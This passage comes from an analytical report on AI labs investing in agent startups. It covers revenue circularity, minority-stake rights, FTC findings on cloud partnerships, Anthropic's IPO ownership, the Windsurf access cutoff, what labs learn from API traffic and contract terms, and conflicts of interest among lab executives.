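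The investments are also small compared with the labs' sales. At list prices, the whole Y Combinator offer equals about 1 percent of the $33.24 billion in revenue that SmartAsset gives for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic did not make the offer, but its revenue indicates the scale. Portfolio companies could still account for a larger share of a lab's revenue if they later bought far more than the lab had invested, but they would have to pay for most of those purchases with other money, which weakens the charge that labs are funding their own sales.

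Much more money goes from suppliers to the labs and back. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, along with a computing deal with Nvidia and a partnership with Amazon. Anthropic's Series H announcement, carried by the Singaporean state investor GIC, lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors and describes new computing agreements with Amazon. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that $42 billion of Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's rent for chips.

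PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties, and warns that a retreat by either would hurt both its funding and its revenue. According to SmartAsset, later figures from Anthropic show that no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The two descriptions may be compatible if Anthropic counts businesses that buy its models through a cloud company as separate customers.

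These deals show how an investment and a purchase can be parts of one bargain, but they are a poor guide to investments in startups, where much less money is involved. A cloud company that invests in a lab may get billions of dollars back in computing fees. Even if Isara had spent the whole $94 million on OpenAI's models, it would not have added noticeably to OpenAI's revenue.

Inflated valuations are a separate problem from inflated revenue. An investor can join a new round at a higher price and then use that price to mark up the shares it already holds. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's Series H when it already owned a large stake. But Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and many others invested in the same round, and they had no cloud services to sell to Anthropic. Isara's round also included investors with no models to sell. They provide some check on the price, though a weaker one if they invested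 partly because OpenAI had. The uncapped SAFEs offered to the Y Combinator startups set no valuation, so any inflation would have to come from the investors who price the next round.

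## How much influence does a minority stake give?

A minority shareholder normally can't tell a company what to do. Its influence depends partly on the votes its shares carry, but more on the rights it negotiates in the investment contract and on what else the company needs from it. Isara and its investors have not published the terms of the investment, so outsiders can't tell which special rights, if any, OpenAI has.

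### Votes and vetoes

Shareholders elect directors and approve a few major decisions, such as a merger. An investor with 4 percent will rarely decide such a vote in a young startup, because the founders usually still own most of the shares. Some investors start with no vote. OpenAI, for example, asked Y Combinator startups for a SAFE, an instrument that carries no votes until it turns into shares.

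Protective provisions usually matter more than a minority investor's votes. These contract terms let investors veto listed decisions even if they would lose an ordinary vote. Priced early rounds in the US normally include them. The list typically covers selling or closing the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of the investors' own, paying dividends and, often, borrowing above a set amount. It does not normally cover everyday choices, such as which AI model the product runs on.

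Holders of preferred shares usually exercise the veto by majority vote, so an investor's power depends on how much of the preferred stock it owns, not how much of the company. Suppose a startup sells 15 percent of itself as preferred shares, and a lab buys 8 of those 15 percentage points. The lab then owns 53 percent of the preferred shares and can block a sale of the company by itself. If it had bought only 4 points, it would own 27 percent and need other holders' votes to block the sale.

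The lab can also lose its veto later. If the startup sells another 20 percent stake to new investors, and all the preferred shares vote together, the lab would hold 6.4 percent of the company and only 20 percent of the preferred shares. To keep a veto, it would have to negotiate a separate one for itself, which founders and other investors tend to resist.

### Directors and observers

Directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve budgets and decide whether to recommend a sale. In a startup's first large priced round, the lead investor commonly gets one seat on a board of three or five. Smaller investors usually get none, and many seed-stage boards consist only of founders. A director owes duties to the company as a whole, so a lab's appointee can't simply vote for whatever suits the lab. The appointee would also normally leave the room while the board discussed a contract with the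 lab.

A board observer may attend meetings and see the board's papers but can't vote. Startups sometimes offer this role instead when a strategic investor asks for a board seat. Observers can still sway a discussion. They generally don't owe the company a director's duties, so the contract has to specify what they must keep confidential and when they must leave a meeting.

Microsoft gave up its observer role at OpenAI in July 2024. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, notes that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI.

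### First refusal on a sale

A right of first refusal lets its holder match someone else's offer. Early funding rounds usually include a limited version. If a founder wants to sell shares, the company and then the investors can buy them on the terms an outsider has offered. This mostly keeps strangers from becoming shareholders.

A right of first refusal over the whole company is much more powerful. It is not a standard term, but strategic investors sometimes ask for it, and lawyers for startups generally advise against granting it. A competing bidder would have to spend weeks examining the company, knowing that the investor could then buy it by matching the price. Many bidders would not bother, which leaves the startup with fewer offers and probably a lower price. A common compromise is a right of notice, under which the startup must tell the investor about an offer and perhaps wait a few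 days before accepting it. This gives the investor time to make its own bid, but the startup can still sell to someone else.

### Exclusivity and equal treatment

An exclusivity clause could stop a startup from using other labs' models or selling to the investor's competitors. Early rounds don't typically include one, because ordinary venture funds have little use for it. A lab that wanted one would probably put it in a separate supply contract.

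Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025 the companies replaced that arrangement with a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025. Even a very large investor may therefore lose its exclusivity once the company it invested in has grown.

Investors can also ask for parity, meaning treatment at least as good as anyone else gets. In at least one partnership that FTC staff examined, the AI developer could not release new models through its own API before they were available on its investor's cloud, or reserve substantially better models for its API. A clause like this leaves the developer free to work with others but takes away one of its main ways to compete with its investor.

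### Paying in stages

An investor can promise a total sum and pay it in parts as the company meets agreed milestones. This limits the investor's losses if the company fails. It also gives the investor some control over the company's priorities, because founders will work toward whatever releases the next payment. Staged payments are common in biotechnology, where a trial result makes a clear milestone. Software investors more often pay the whole sum when the round closes.

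A founder may listen to a lab that has no contractual power over the company, because the startup will probably need another funding round within a year or two. If a lab that knows the product well declines to invest again, other investors will wonder why.

### What the FTC staff found

The best evidence of how these rights work together comes from much larger deals. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements, internal documents about the reasons for them, and details of any governance rights. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and the FTC published its staff's report in January 2025.

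The staff could read contracts and internal documents that reporters had not seen. But to protect trade secrets, the published version often attributes a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. The staff did not collect evidence from other companies in the market or attempt a formal legal or economic analysis. Two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

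The formal control rights were fairly modest and varied between partnerships. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. The staff also found that some companies had used these rights more than others.

The spending commitments were more substantial. By January 2025, Amazon had announced $8 billion in investments in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. At least one cloud company said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate deals. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

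The partnerships also gave the cloud companies sensitive information, including customer counts, revenue trends and details of how the developers built their models. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Such access can help an investor compete with a company it partly owns, even if it has no say in that company's decisions.

Switching costs could make the developers more dependent. Some were contractual, since a developer that has promised to spend billions with one cloud company has less to spend with another. Others were technical. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, and software written for one type of chip may need rewriting for another.

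FTC staff concluded that the partnerships could raise switching costs and affect access to computing power, but left open whether they had harmed competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs.

### What Amazon and Google got from Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 stock market filing and the attached contracts provide a more recent example. The company listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the two investors' positions from the final prospectus.

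| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Anthropic at listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Votes | None | None |
| Value at the $83 offer price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Money put in | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Least Anthropic must spend with it | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

According to Anthropic, the partners' non-voting shares generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The investors therefore lose little resale value by holding shares without votes.

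Even with voting rights, Amazon and Google would not have controlled Anthropic. The founders' special share outweighs all the others combined in a general vote, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust with the employees' support. On that reading, the founders, employees and trustees share power over Anthropic, and none of them answer to Amazon or Google.

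The 12 percent cap that Rijo reported limits Amazon's right to convert its notes into shares, not its total stake. Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to for the listing. Lichtenberg does not explain how Amazon holds 14.6 percent with the cap in force. Shares it bought outright, such as those in the Series H round, may be part of the explanation.

Amazon's unconverted notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Converting them all would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 percent and add about $128 billion at the offer price. The cap does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon, because Amazon decides whether to waive it. Amazon may prefer to keep its formal stake small, because larger holdings can bring extra accounting rules and more attention from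 regulators.

Google has a similar arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing would shrink if the full amount took Google past an agreed ownership threshold, and a note would cover the rest.

Some of the funding promised by Google and Amazon depends on milestones. Google set revenue targets, which give Anthropic another reason to grow quickly, while Amazon's conditions concern Amazon's own performance. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility that expires 30 months after the listing and opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue and capacity targets in the published contracts, so it's hard to judge how demanding they are.

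A lender can put pressure on a company without owning any of it. For example, Rijo reports that the Broadcom notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period.

Anthropic's need for computing power and customers gives Amazon and Google more influence than their shares do. Its computing contracts require minimum spending that averages about $27.5 billion a year, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces supplied about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may prioritize their own computing needs or those of competitors they have invested in.

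Some of this dependence came with the investment. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes a single agreement that combined the new money with more than $100 billion of spending on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic says the spending covers several generations of Amazon's own chips, which makes it harder to move to another cloud later.

### Where the comparison fails

In these deals, the lab receives the investment, and it has far more bargaining power than a young agent startup. A lab investing in such a startup could ask for similar terms and meet less resistance, unless several labs want to invest.

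A startup may also find it easier to leave a lab than the cloud deals suggest. OpenAI needed well over a year to change clouds. A startup that reaches its model through an API can often connect to another lab's model in days, though it may need weeks or months to test its agents and restore their performance. And a lab that invests a few million dollars may not bother to negotiate the special rights that Amazon or Google would want for billions. The FTC staff cautioned against applying their findings even to other partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

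### Dependence on the lab's model

A startup can depend on a lab even when the lab has no votes, vetoes or seat on its board. A Y Combinator startup that took OpenAI's $2 million in tokens and used $100,000 worth a month could run for 20 months before paying for any. After that, it would need another $100,000 a month, a cheaper model or more credits from OpenAI. The SAFE gives OpenAI no say in which it chooses, but a startup that has built its product around free tokens has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

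Anthropic showed how much power a supplier can have in June 2025, when it sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf was a startup that made an AI coding tool, and news outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying it for about $3 billion. Anthropic was not known to own any shares in Windsurf.

Windsurf had also failed to get direct access to the Claude 4 models when they came out in May. The American Bazaar reported that competing tools, including Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access from the start. Windsurf's users could still use Claude Sonnet 4 by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, but this was less convenient than having it built in.

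Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity but Anthropic had refused, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Anthropic first said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, then confirmed that the main reason was the reports of OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025) and also cited a shortage of computing power.

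The two reasons are compatible, since a lab that can't serve all its customers has an obvious reason to drop one that may soon belong to a competitor. But van Klinken (2025) points out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone publicly knew. Anthropic had also launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February, so it could gain from weakening Windsurf even if OpenAI never bought it. There is no direct evidence that this potential gain influenced the decision.

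Windsurf soon found other companies to provide the older Claude models, but not Claude 4. OpenAI's bid later failed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, took over what remained, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Losing Claude may have made Windsurf less attractive to a buyer, but the bid could have failed for other reasons.

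Cursor, by comparison, seemed to have Claude 4 from launch, even though the OpenAI Startup Fund had led a seed round in Anysphere, its maker. So Anthropic supplied a startup despite a small stake bearing OpenAI's name, though reports of a full takeover stopped it from supplying another. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the fund contained none of OpenAI's own money. But the cases suggest that a startup can accept an investment linked to one lab and keep access to another's models, at least while it stays independent.

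### Are small stakes passive?

Most small stakes can reasonably be treated as passive. An investor with a few percent usually has no board seat and can't block a sale alone, and later funding rounds shrink its holding. Amazon and Google each own more than an eighth of Anthropic but have no vote. Governance rights alone would give little reason to worry about a lab that owns 2 percent of an agent startup.

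The opposing view is that a startup can't safely ignore an investor that also supplies its most important input. Lichtenberg reports that Khan told Axios the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic's prospectus describes the conflicts as hard to anticipate or mitigate. Suppliers do have power over startups, but people who hold this view can wrongly attribute that power to the shares. Anthropic could restrict Windsurf's access without owning any of the company, and if it had owned a stake, selling it would not have reduced that power.

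A minority stake adds most to a lab's influence when it comes with terms that increase the startup's dependence on the lab or make that dependence harder to escape. Free credits, for example, can lead the startup to put off testing another lab's model, and a right of first refusal can discourage a competing lab from buying the startup. Without such terms, a lab has roughly the same power over the startup as over any other customer, though its shares give it some reason to treat the startup better.

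A startup whose product works well on only one lab's model is vulnerable to that lab even if the lab owns none of it, while a startup that regularly tests its agents on two labs' models can risk disagreeing with either. A supplier can put pressure on a startup by raising prices, delaying access or cutting it off, but without further rights it can't replace the chief executive or veto a sale.

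## What information passes between the lab and the startup?

An agent startup that buys API access shows the lab a good deal about how its product works, even if the lab owns none of its shares. A model normally retains no information between requests, so for every step the agent takes, the startup's software has to send the model its instructions, a description of each tool it may use, and a record of the work so far. An investment opens further channels for information that the API traffic doesn't contain, such as the startup's financial accounts, plans and unbuilt ideas.

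### What the lab can learn

A bookkeeping agent's prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request, might explain, for example, how to handle a payment that could match two invoices. The startup may have worked out that rule over months of mistakes. The tool descriptions list the accounting systems the agent connects to and what it may do in each. If the agent tries the same step five times, the traffic shows where it fails, and a jump in one kind of request shows what customers want. The lab doesn't see the startup's tests, its prices or the code that runs on its own servers.

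In a multi-agent system, the messages between agents also pass through the API if every agent runs on the same lab's models. The lab then has the data it would need to work out how the startup divides up a task. That method is most of the product for a company like Isara, though it isn't public which models Isara uses.

The lab also learns from pitches. Founders seeking money have to explain why their product works, and venture investors generally refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement before hearing a pitch. Most founders get no investment. The Anthology Fund processed many thousands of applications in its first nine months and backed just over 20 startups, according to Menlo Ventures' *Inside Anthology Day* (2025). Menlo doesn't disclose how many of the applications Anthropic's staff saw. A lab that reads such applications learns what hundreds of teams expect the next product to be,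 and it has few obligations to the teams it turns down.

After the deal closes, information rights may entitle the lab to regular financial statements and a budget. The National Venture Capital Association's model contract, a common starting point in the US, gives these rights only to larger investors. It also lets the startup withhold trade secrets and deny these rights to an investor that its board considers a competitor. A lab that owns 1 or 2 percent of a startup may therefore receive less information than cloud companies got from the labs they invested in. FTC staff found that the cloud companies' information included customer counts and revenue trends.

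Board papers reveal more, because directors discuss which customers are leaving and what to build next. *Swimming with Sharks*, a 2008 study of corporate investment in startups by Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, quotes a software founder who wanted corporate investors only as advisers or observers, so that the board could still meet without them. Several corporate investors also told the researchers that they avoided board seats because a director's duties could clash with their employer's interests.

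Engineers from the lab who help fix a startup's agent may see code and failed test runs that no investor report would include. Startup employees who later move to the lab bring more information with them. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Isara are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids these employees to take files or use protected secrets, but a researcher who spent a year learning that one way of coordinating agents fails is unlikely to try it again in the next job.

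### What the startup can learn

Labs also pass information to startups, usually to many at once. At the first Anthology event, held at Anthropic's offices in spring 2025, staff described the latest models and what was coming next, and gave founders access to something not yet public. A startup that finds out before launch where a new model breaks its agent can have a working version ready on release day.

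The founders also got advice on building agents. One founder, who had had little success sending different requests to different models, told Menlo Ventures that the most useful idea was to send them to the same model with different instructions. The advice may well be sound, but it also keeps all of the startup's requests with one supplier.

A lab's engineers know what works partly because they have helped many customers. They can therefore give a startup general advice based on what its competitor worked hard to learn, without copying any code or naming the competitor.

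Former lab employees also bring information to startups. Isara's recruits from OpenAI, Google and Meta may know which methods those labs tried and dropped. They normally still owe their old employers confidentiality, and their knowledge soon goes out of date because the field moves so fast. A startup such as Harvey, which has investors linked to two labs, could in principle pass one lab's plans to the other, so both labs have a reason to tell it less.

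### What the API terms allow

The labs' terms for business customers protect them fairly well against training on their data, but much less well against other kinds of learning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the lab train on customers' data? | Only if the customer agrees | No | Not from paid use; yes from free use |
| What else may it do or has it done with the data? | Provide the service, prevent abuse, classify requests automatically | Published a study of what customers use its models for | Check for abuse, meet legal duties |
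| What may customers not build? | Competing AI models, using the output | Competing products or services | Competing AI models |

Google's column reflects its terms as of 2025. OpenAI's business terms are dated January 2026, and *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, records no change through October. Anthropic's terms took effect in June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

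A lab can learn from customers' data without training on it. OpenAI may run business data through automated classifiers, partly "to better understand how our services are used", according to the wording ConductAtlas reproduces. The resulting labels contain none of the data itself, but by counting them OpenAI could still learn, for example, that requests to match invoices had tripled in a year. That is much of what it would want to know before building a bookkeeping agent. Anthropic likewise sorted a sample of API traffic by task for a study published in September 2025.

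Feedback has even less protection. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 lets OpenAI use customers' feedback on its services without restriction or payment. Suppose a founder tells an OpenAI engineer that the model loses track of its task after 40 steps, and that a short written summary every ten steps fixes the problem. The complaint is clearly feedback, and the fix may be too.

The limits on customers are stricter because they restrict how a startup can train models on output it owns. Records of its agent's successful work are probably the best material an agent startup has for training a cheaper model of its own. OpenAI lets customers use output to train classifiers for internal use or to customize a model through OpenAI's own service, but not to develop a model that competes with OpenAI. The startup may therefore be unable to use even years of these records to replace its supplier.

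Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* go further and bar customers from using its services to build any competing product or service. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic supplies models to Cursor, which suggests that it doesn't apply the clause to every competitor, but a competing startup that uses its models still depends on Anthropic choosing not to enforce the clause.

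### What outsiders can check

Under its confidentiality clause, OpenAI may use a customer's confidential information only for the purposes of the agreement and share it only with people who need it. As written, the clause should keep prompts and outputs away from OpenAI's investment staff and from anyone designing a competing agent.

But a breach would be hard to prove. The clause doesn't cover information that OpenAI develops independently, and teams working with the same model often arrive at similar designs. If OpenAI released an agent much like a customer's, the customer could not tell from the product alone whether OpenAI had read its prompts, looked at usage totals or had the same idea.

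Customers can request an independent auditor's report once a year. The audits cover security controls, which may include limits on who can open customer data, but they aren't designed to show what a product team infers from usage totals. The reports are confidential, so a customer can't publish what it finds in them.

Deleting the data gives better protection than restricting its use, because nobody can later study text that no longer exists. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards prompts and responses once it has processed them and its staff can't review them. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system meant to keep monitoring for dangerous use under that arrangement. Customers still have to trust OpenAI's account of its systems.

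A startup that proved a leak might recover little. OpenAI's total liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except in cases such as gross negligence or willful misconduct. A startup that had paid $600,000 in that time could get no more than that for a careless leak, however much the idea was worth. A startup that had used free credits might have paid almost nothing. Most disputes also go to private arbitration, so other startups may never hear about them.

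### When founders take money from a possible competitor

Founders faced this problem long before AI agents. Katila and colleagues followed 701 US technology startups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. The startups worked in software, electronics, communications, biotechnology and medical technology. At least one operating company invested in about a fifth of the rounds, and 55 percent of the startups had a corporate investor at some point.

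The researchers compared such investors to sharks because they may offer a startup the most useful resources but also pose the greatest risk to its technology. Founders were more likely to accept such an investor when they needed a lot of money or access to manufacturing, and when they could protect themselves. The table shows how much the probability of a corporate investment changes when each factor increases by one standard deviation.

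| Factor | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Money needed, measured by the size of the round | +10% |
| Need for manufacturing | +4% |
| Later funding round | +4% |
| Effectiveness of trade secrets in the industry | +2% |
| Effectiveness of patents in the industry | Not significant |

These effects are modest, and some of the measures are crude. The figures for patents and secrecy came from a 1994 survey of research managers that gave only one value per industry, so the researchers couldn't distinguish a startup that guarded its secrets well from one in the same industry that didn't. Corporations may also prefer later rounds simply because the startup has proved itself by then.

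Patents did matter in a narrower group of deals. *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) examined 1,646 very young startups that raised money in the 1990s. It found that where intellectual property had weak protection, a corporation was less likely to invest in a startup whose invention targeted the corporation's own industry, but where protection was strong, this overlap made a deal more likely.

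A founder has to describe an idea to sell shares in it, and a company in the same industry is best placed to copy it. A founder with a strong patent can risk the conversation, but otherwise it is safer to say little or find another investor. This is compatible with the result from Katila and colleagues, who pooled all corporate investors, including many that posed little threat. The country may matter too. *Swimming with sharks in Europe*, a replication of their study, argues that the legal setting affects how well legal defenses protect a startup's knowledge.

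Both American studies recorded which deals took place, but not whether an investor stole anything. There is better evidence that corporate investors learn from startups, including the rise in patent citations that Ma found. *Learning from Startups* (2009) followed 40 makers of telecommunications equipment and found that they produced more knowledge in areas new to them when they invested in a moderately diverse set of startups. Diversity had a greater effect when the startups had codified their knowledge, for example by writing it down.

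This kind of learning doesn't necessarily hurt the startup, and founders who hope to sell the company may even want it. But an agent's prompts and tool descriptions are written in plain language, so an investor who sees them should find them unusually easy to absorb.

### Do the same defenses protect agent software?

Patents probably help least. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2014, US patents on abstract software methods have been hard to defend, and a startup would struggle to detect a copied method inside a lab's systems. Patent offices also generally publish applications after 18 months, so every other competitor can learn how the method works. Katila and colleagues suspected that this loss of surprise was one reason patents made so little difference in their data.

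Secrecy is cheaper, and the law protects trade secrets as long as the owner takes reasonable care of them. Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger (2012), in *The Interplay of Legal, Temporal, and Social Defenses*, point out that legal defenses are relatively expensive for companies with few resources. However, an agent startup can't use a lab's API without sending the lab some of its secrets. Users have also repeatedly gotten commercial agents to reveal their instructions.

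A startup can keep some information from a lab by splitting the work between models. It might send routine steps to one lab's model and sensitive steps to another's, or run the most revealing steps on its own servers using a model with downloadable weights. Splitting the work takes engineering time and may make the agent worse, so it is hardest for young companies, which are also the ones that most need the protection.

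In the older data, waiting until a later funding round protected startups partly because a finished product is harder to steer or copy than an idea. Isara took money from OpenAI before it had a product on the market, and OpenAI made its offer to Y Combinator startups when many of them were only months old. Waiting also protects an agent startup less than it protected a chip designer in 1990, because the lab receives the startup's API traffic from the first prototype onward. If the startup waits a year, the lab may also have built the product itself.

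A fourth defense is a well-connected investor who can damage a corporation's reputation if it mistreats the startup. *Social defences technology ventures and funding partners* (Battistini, 2015) reports that Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger later found that such relationships can make up for weak secrecy or bad timing. Independent venture firms took part in 84 percent of the corporate rounds that Katila and colleagues studied. One corporate investor told them that his company welcomed a second corporation in the round, so that the startup didn't look like his company's vehicle.

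For agent startups, this defense depends on finding a neutral investor. Menlo Ventures, for instance, owns shares in Anthropic, so it might lose money by confronting the lab. Even an independent investor can only punish misuse it can see. It can, however, insist on board meetings that exclude the lab and on limits to the information the lab receives.

Dushnitsky and Shaver would expect a lab's investment in an agent startup to be rare, because the two companies' businesses overlap and patents offer little protection. The deals may happen anyway because the startup, as a customer, already shows the lab so much. If the lab can see the startup's prompts either way, selling it a 2 percent stake adds less risk than it would if the startup were not already a customer.

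### OpenAI's limits on investors who back its competitors

OpenAI has worried about the same problem as a company raising money. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the competing lab xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024. He and xAI alleged that OpenAI had told investors in its October 2024 round not to fund its competitors.

Altman denied this in a sworn declaration, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He said OpenAI told certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors, though they could still invest in OpenAI. He said the restriction was needed to prevent misuse of sensitive information, and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

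In March 2025 the judge denied xAI an injunction without deciding what OpenAI had told its investors, so the order records Altman's sworn statement but doesn't establish that it was true. xAI had relied mainly on three news articles, which the judge treated as hearsay and gave little weight, and it had no declaration from an investor to confirm its account.

TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* reports that in October 2022 OpenAI's leaders were already considering a stricter rule, a ban on backing competing labs, as they disagreed over early investor Reid Hoffman's decision to start a competing lab, Inflection.

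Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia Capital, which first backed OpenAI in 2021, and Altimeter Capital were both expected to invest in Anthropic. That fits Altman's account, under which an investor could back a competitor but would give up access to OpenAI's information. It would also fit a rule that OpenAI had stopped enforcing. Neither firm's information rights are public.

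OpenAI's argument applies more strongly when a lab invests in an agent startup. A venture firm that owns part of a competitor might pass on the startup's secrets, but a lab that sells its own agents competes with the startup directly. By OpenAI's standard, the startup would be justified in giving such a lab only the information a passive shareholder needs.

### Firewalls, clean teams and separate funds

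A firewall keeps what a lab's deal team learns about a startup from reaching the lab's product and research teams. The lab lists the people who may see the startup's documents, gives only those people access, and logs who opens them. Anyone on the list stays out of decisions about competing products.

Firewalls tend to fail among senior executives and when the lab is evaluating the deal. The executive who approves an investment in an agent startup may also approve the lab's own agent, and can't forget what they know about one when deciding on the other. The deal team often needs a researcher to judge whether the startup's method works, but the best qualified researcher may be the one building the lab's version. A lab that invests to learn about new methods also has less reason to invest if the firewall works.

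A clean team is a small group, often of outside lawyers and consultants, that reads the sensitive material and passes on only its conclusion. Companies commonly use one when they consider buying a competitor. For example, a clean team could tell a lab that a startup's agents finish 80 percent of their tasks, but not how they do it. The arrangement fails if the summary reveals too much, or if team members return to product work soon afterward. It also costs too much for most small investments, but a lab could instead hire one outside engineer to report whether the startup's demonstration is genuine.

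In a separately managed fund, an independent manager receives the startups' accounts and board papers, so the lab doesn't need to see them. The Anthology Fund partly fits this model because Menlo Ventures holds the shares. But founders in the program meet Anthropic's engineers directly, and Menlo says it wants founders to "help shape the future of model development". Information can therefore reach Anthropic without passing through the fund. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promises startups access to its products and research but doesn't mention any limit on how its staff may use what they learn from the startups.

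No frontier lab appears to have published firewall rules for its investments in startups. GV and CapitalG come closest because they make their own investment decisions, but that alone doesn't stop information from reaching Google. The first OpenAI Startup Fund is less separate because its listed managers include a senior OpenAI executive. Labs may have unpublished internal rules, and a startup can ask for such rules to be written into the contract. The contract could require the lab to name the people who will see the startup's documents, exclude product staff, and tell the startup if anyone on the list moves to a competing project.

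Keeping startups' information from OpenAI will be harder with the second OpenAI fund, because OpenAI is reportedly its only investor. A fund manager normally reports to investors on the companies the fund holds, so this manager would be reporting to a company that sells agents. The manager could limit those reports to valuations and returns, but only if OpenAI agrees to receive less information about companies it has funded.

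## What happens when a lab's executives hold stakes of their own?

An executive who owns part of a startup can profit when the lab invests in it, buys from it or makes it look more valuable. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, because a lawsuit exposed the private holdings of two senior executives there in 2026. Most of the companies involved work in areas such as chips, fusion power or payments, and there is no report that either executive owns shares in Isara. The incentives would be the same at an agent startup, where a lab could change the valuation with far less money.

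### How an executive can gain when the lab overpays

Suppose an executive owns 1 percent of a lab and 10 percent of a startup that is really worth $100 million. The lab invests $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $300 million, three times the startup's real value. The new cash makes the startup worth $150 million. The lab owns one seventh of it, or $21.4 million, so it has lost $28.6 million, and the startup's earlier shareholders have gained the same amount. The executive gains $2.9 million through their stake in the startup and loses $0.3 million through their stake in the lab.

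The executive's gain looks even larger on paper. At the new price, their shares appear to be worth $30 million instead of $10 million, and a bank may lend against them.

In this simple case, overpaying benefits any executive who owns a larger fraction of the startup than of the lab. Overpaying for the startup's product can have the same effect. An executive's conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else judge the deal, but a deal that enriches an executive can still be good for the lab.

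### What the law requires

Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty, so they must put its interests ahead of their own when they act for it. They can still invest elsewhere. But under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, some business opportunities belong to the company. If an executive learns of a deal in the company's line of business that the company could afford, they generally have to offer it to the company before taking it. A lab that invests in agent startups could therefore object if an executive privately bought shares the lab wanted. Companies can waive their claim to certain kinds of opportunity in advance.

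When a company deals with a business that one of its executives partly owns, approval by disinterested directors who know the important facts generally protects the deal from challenge. A vote of disinterested shareholders can do the same. Without either approval, a court may ask whether both the price and the process were fair to the company.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) points out that Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight the public benefit should get. This gives a conflicted executive more ways to defend a deal. For example, the executive could defend an investment in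 fusion power as good for humanity even if it looked expensive to shareholders.

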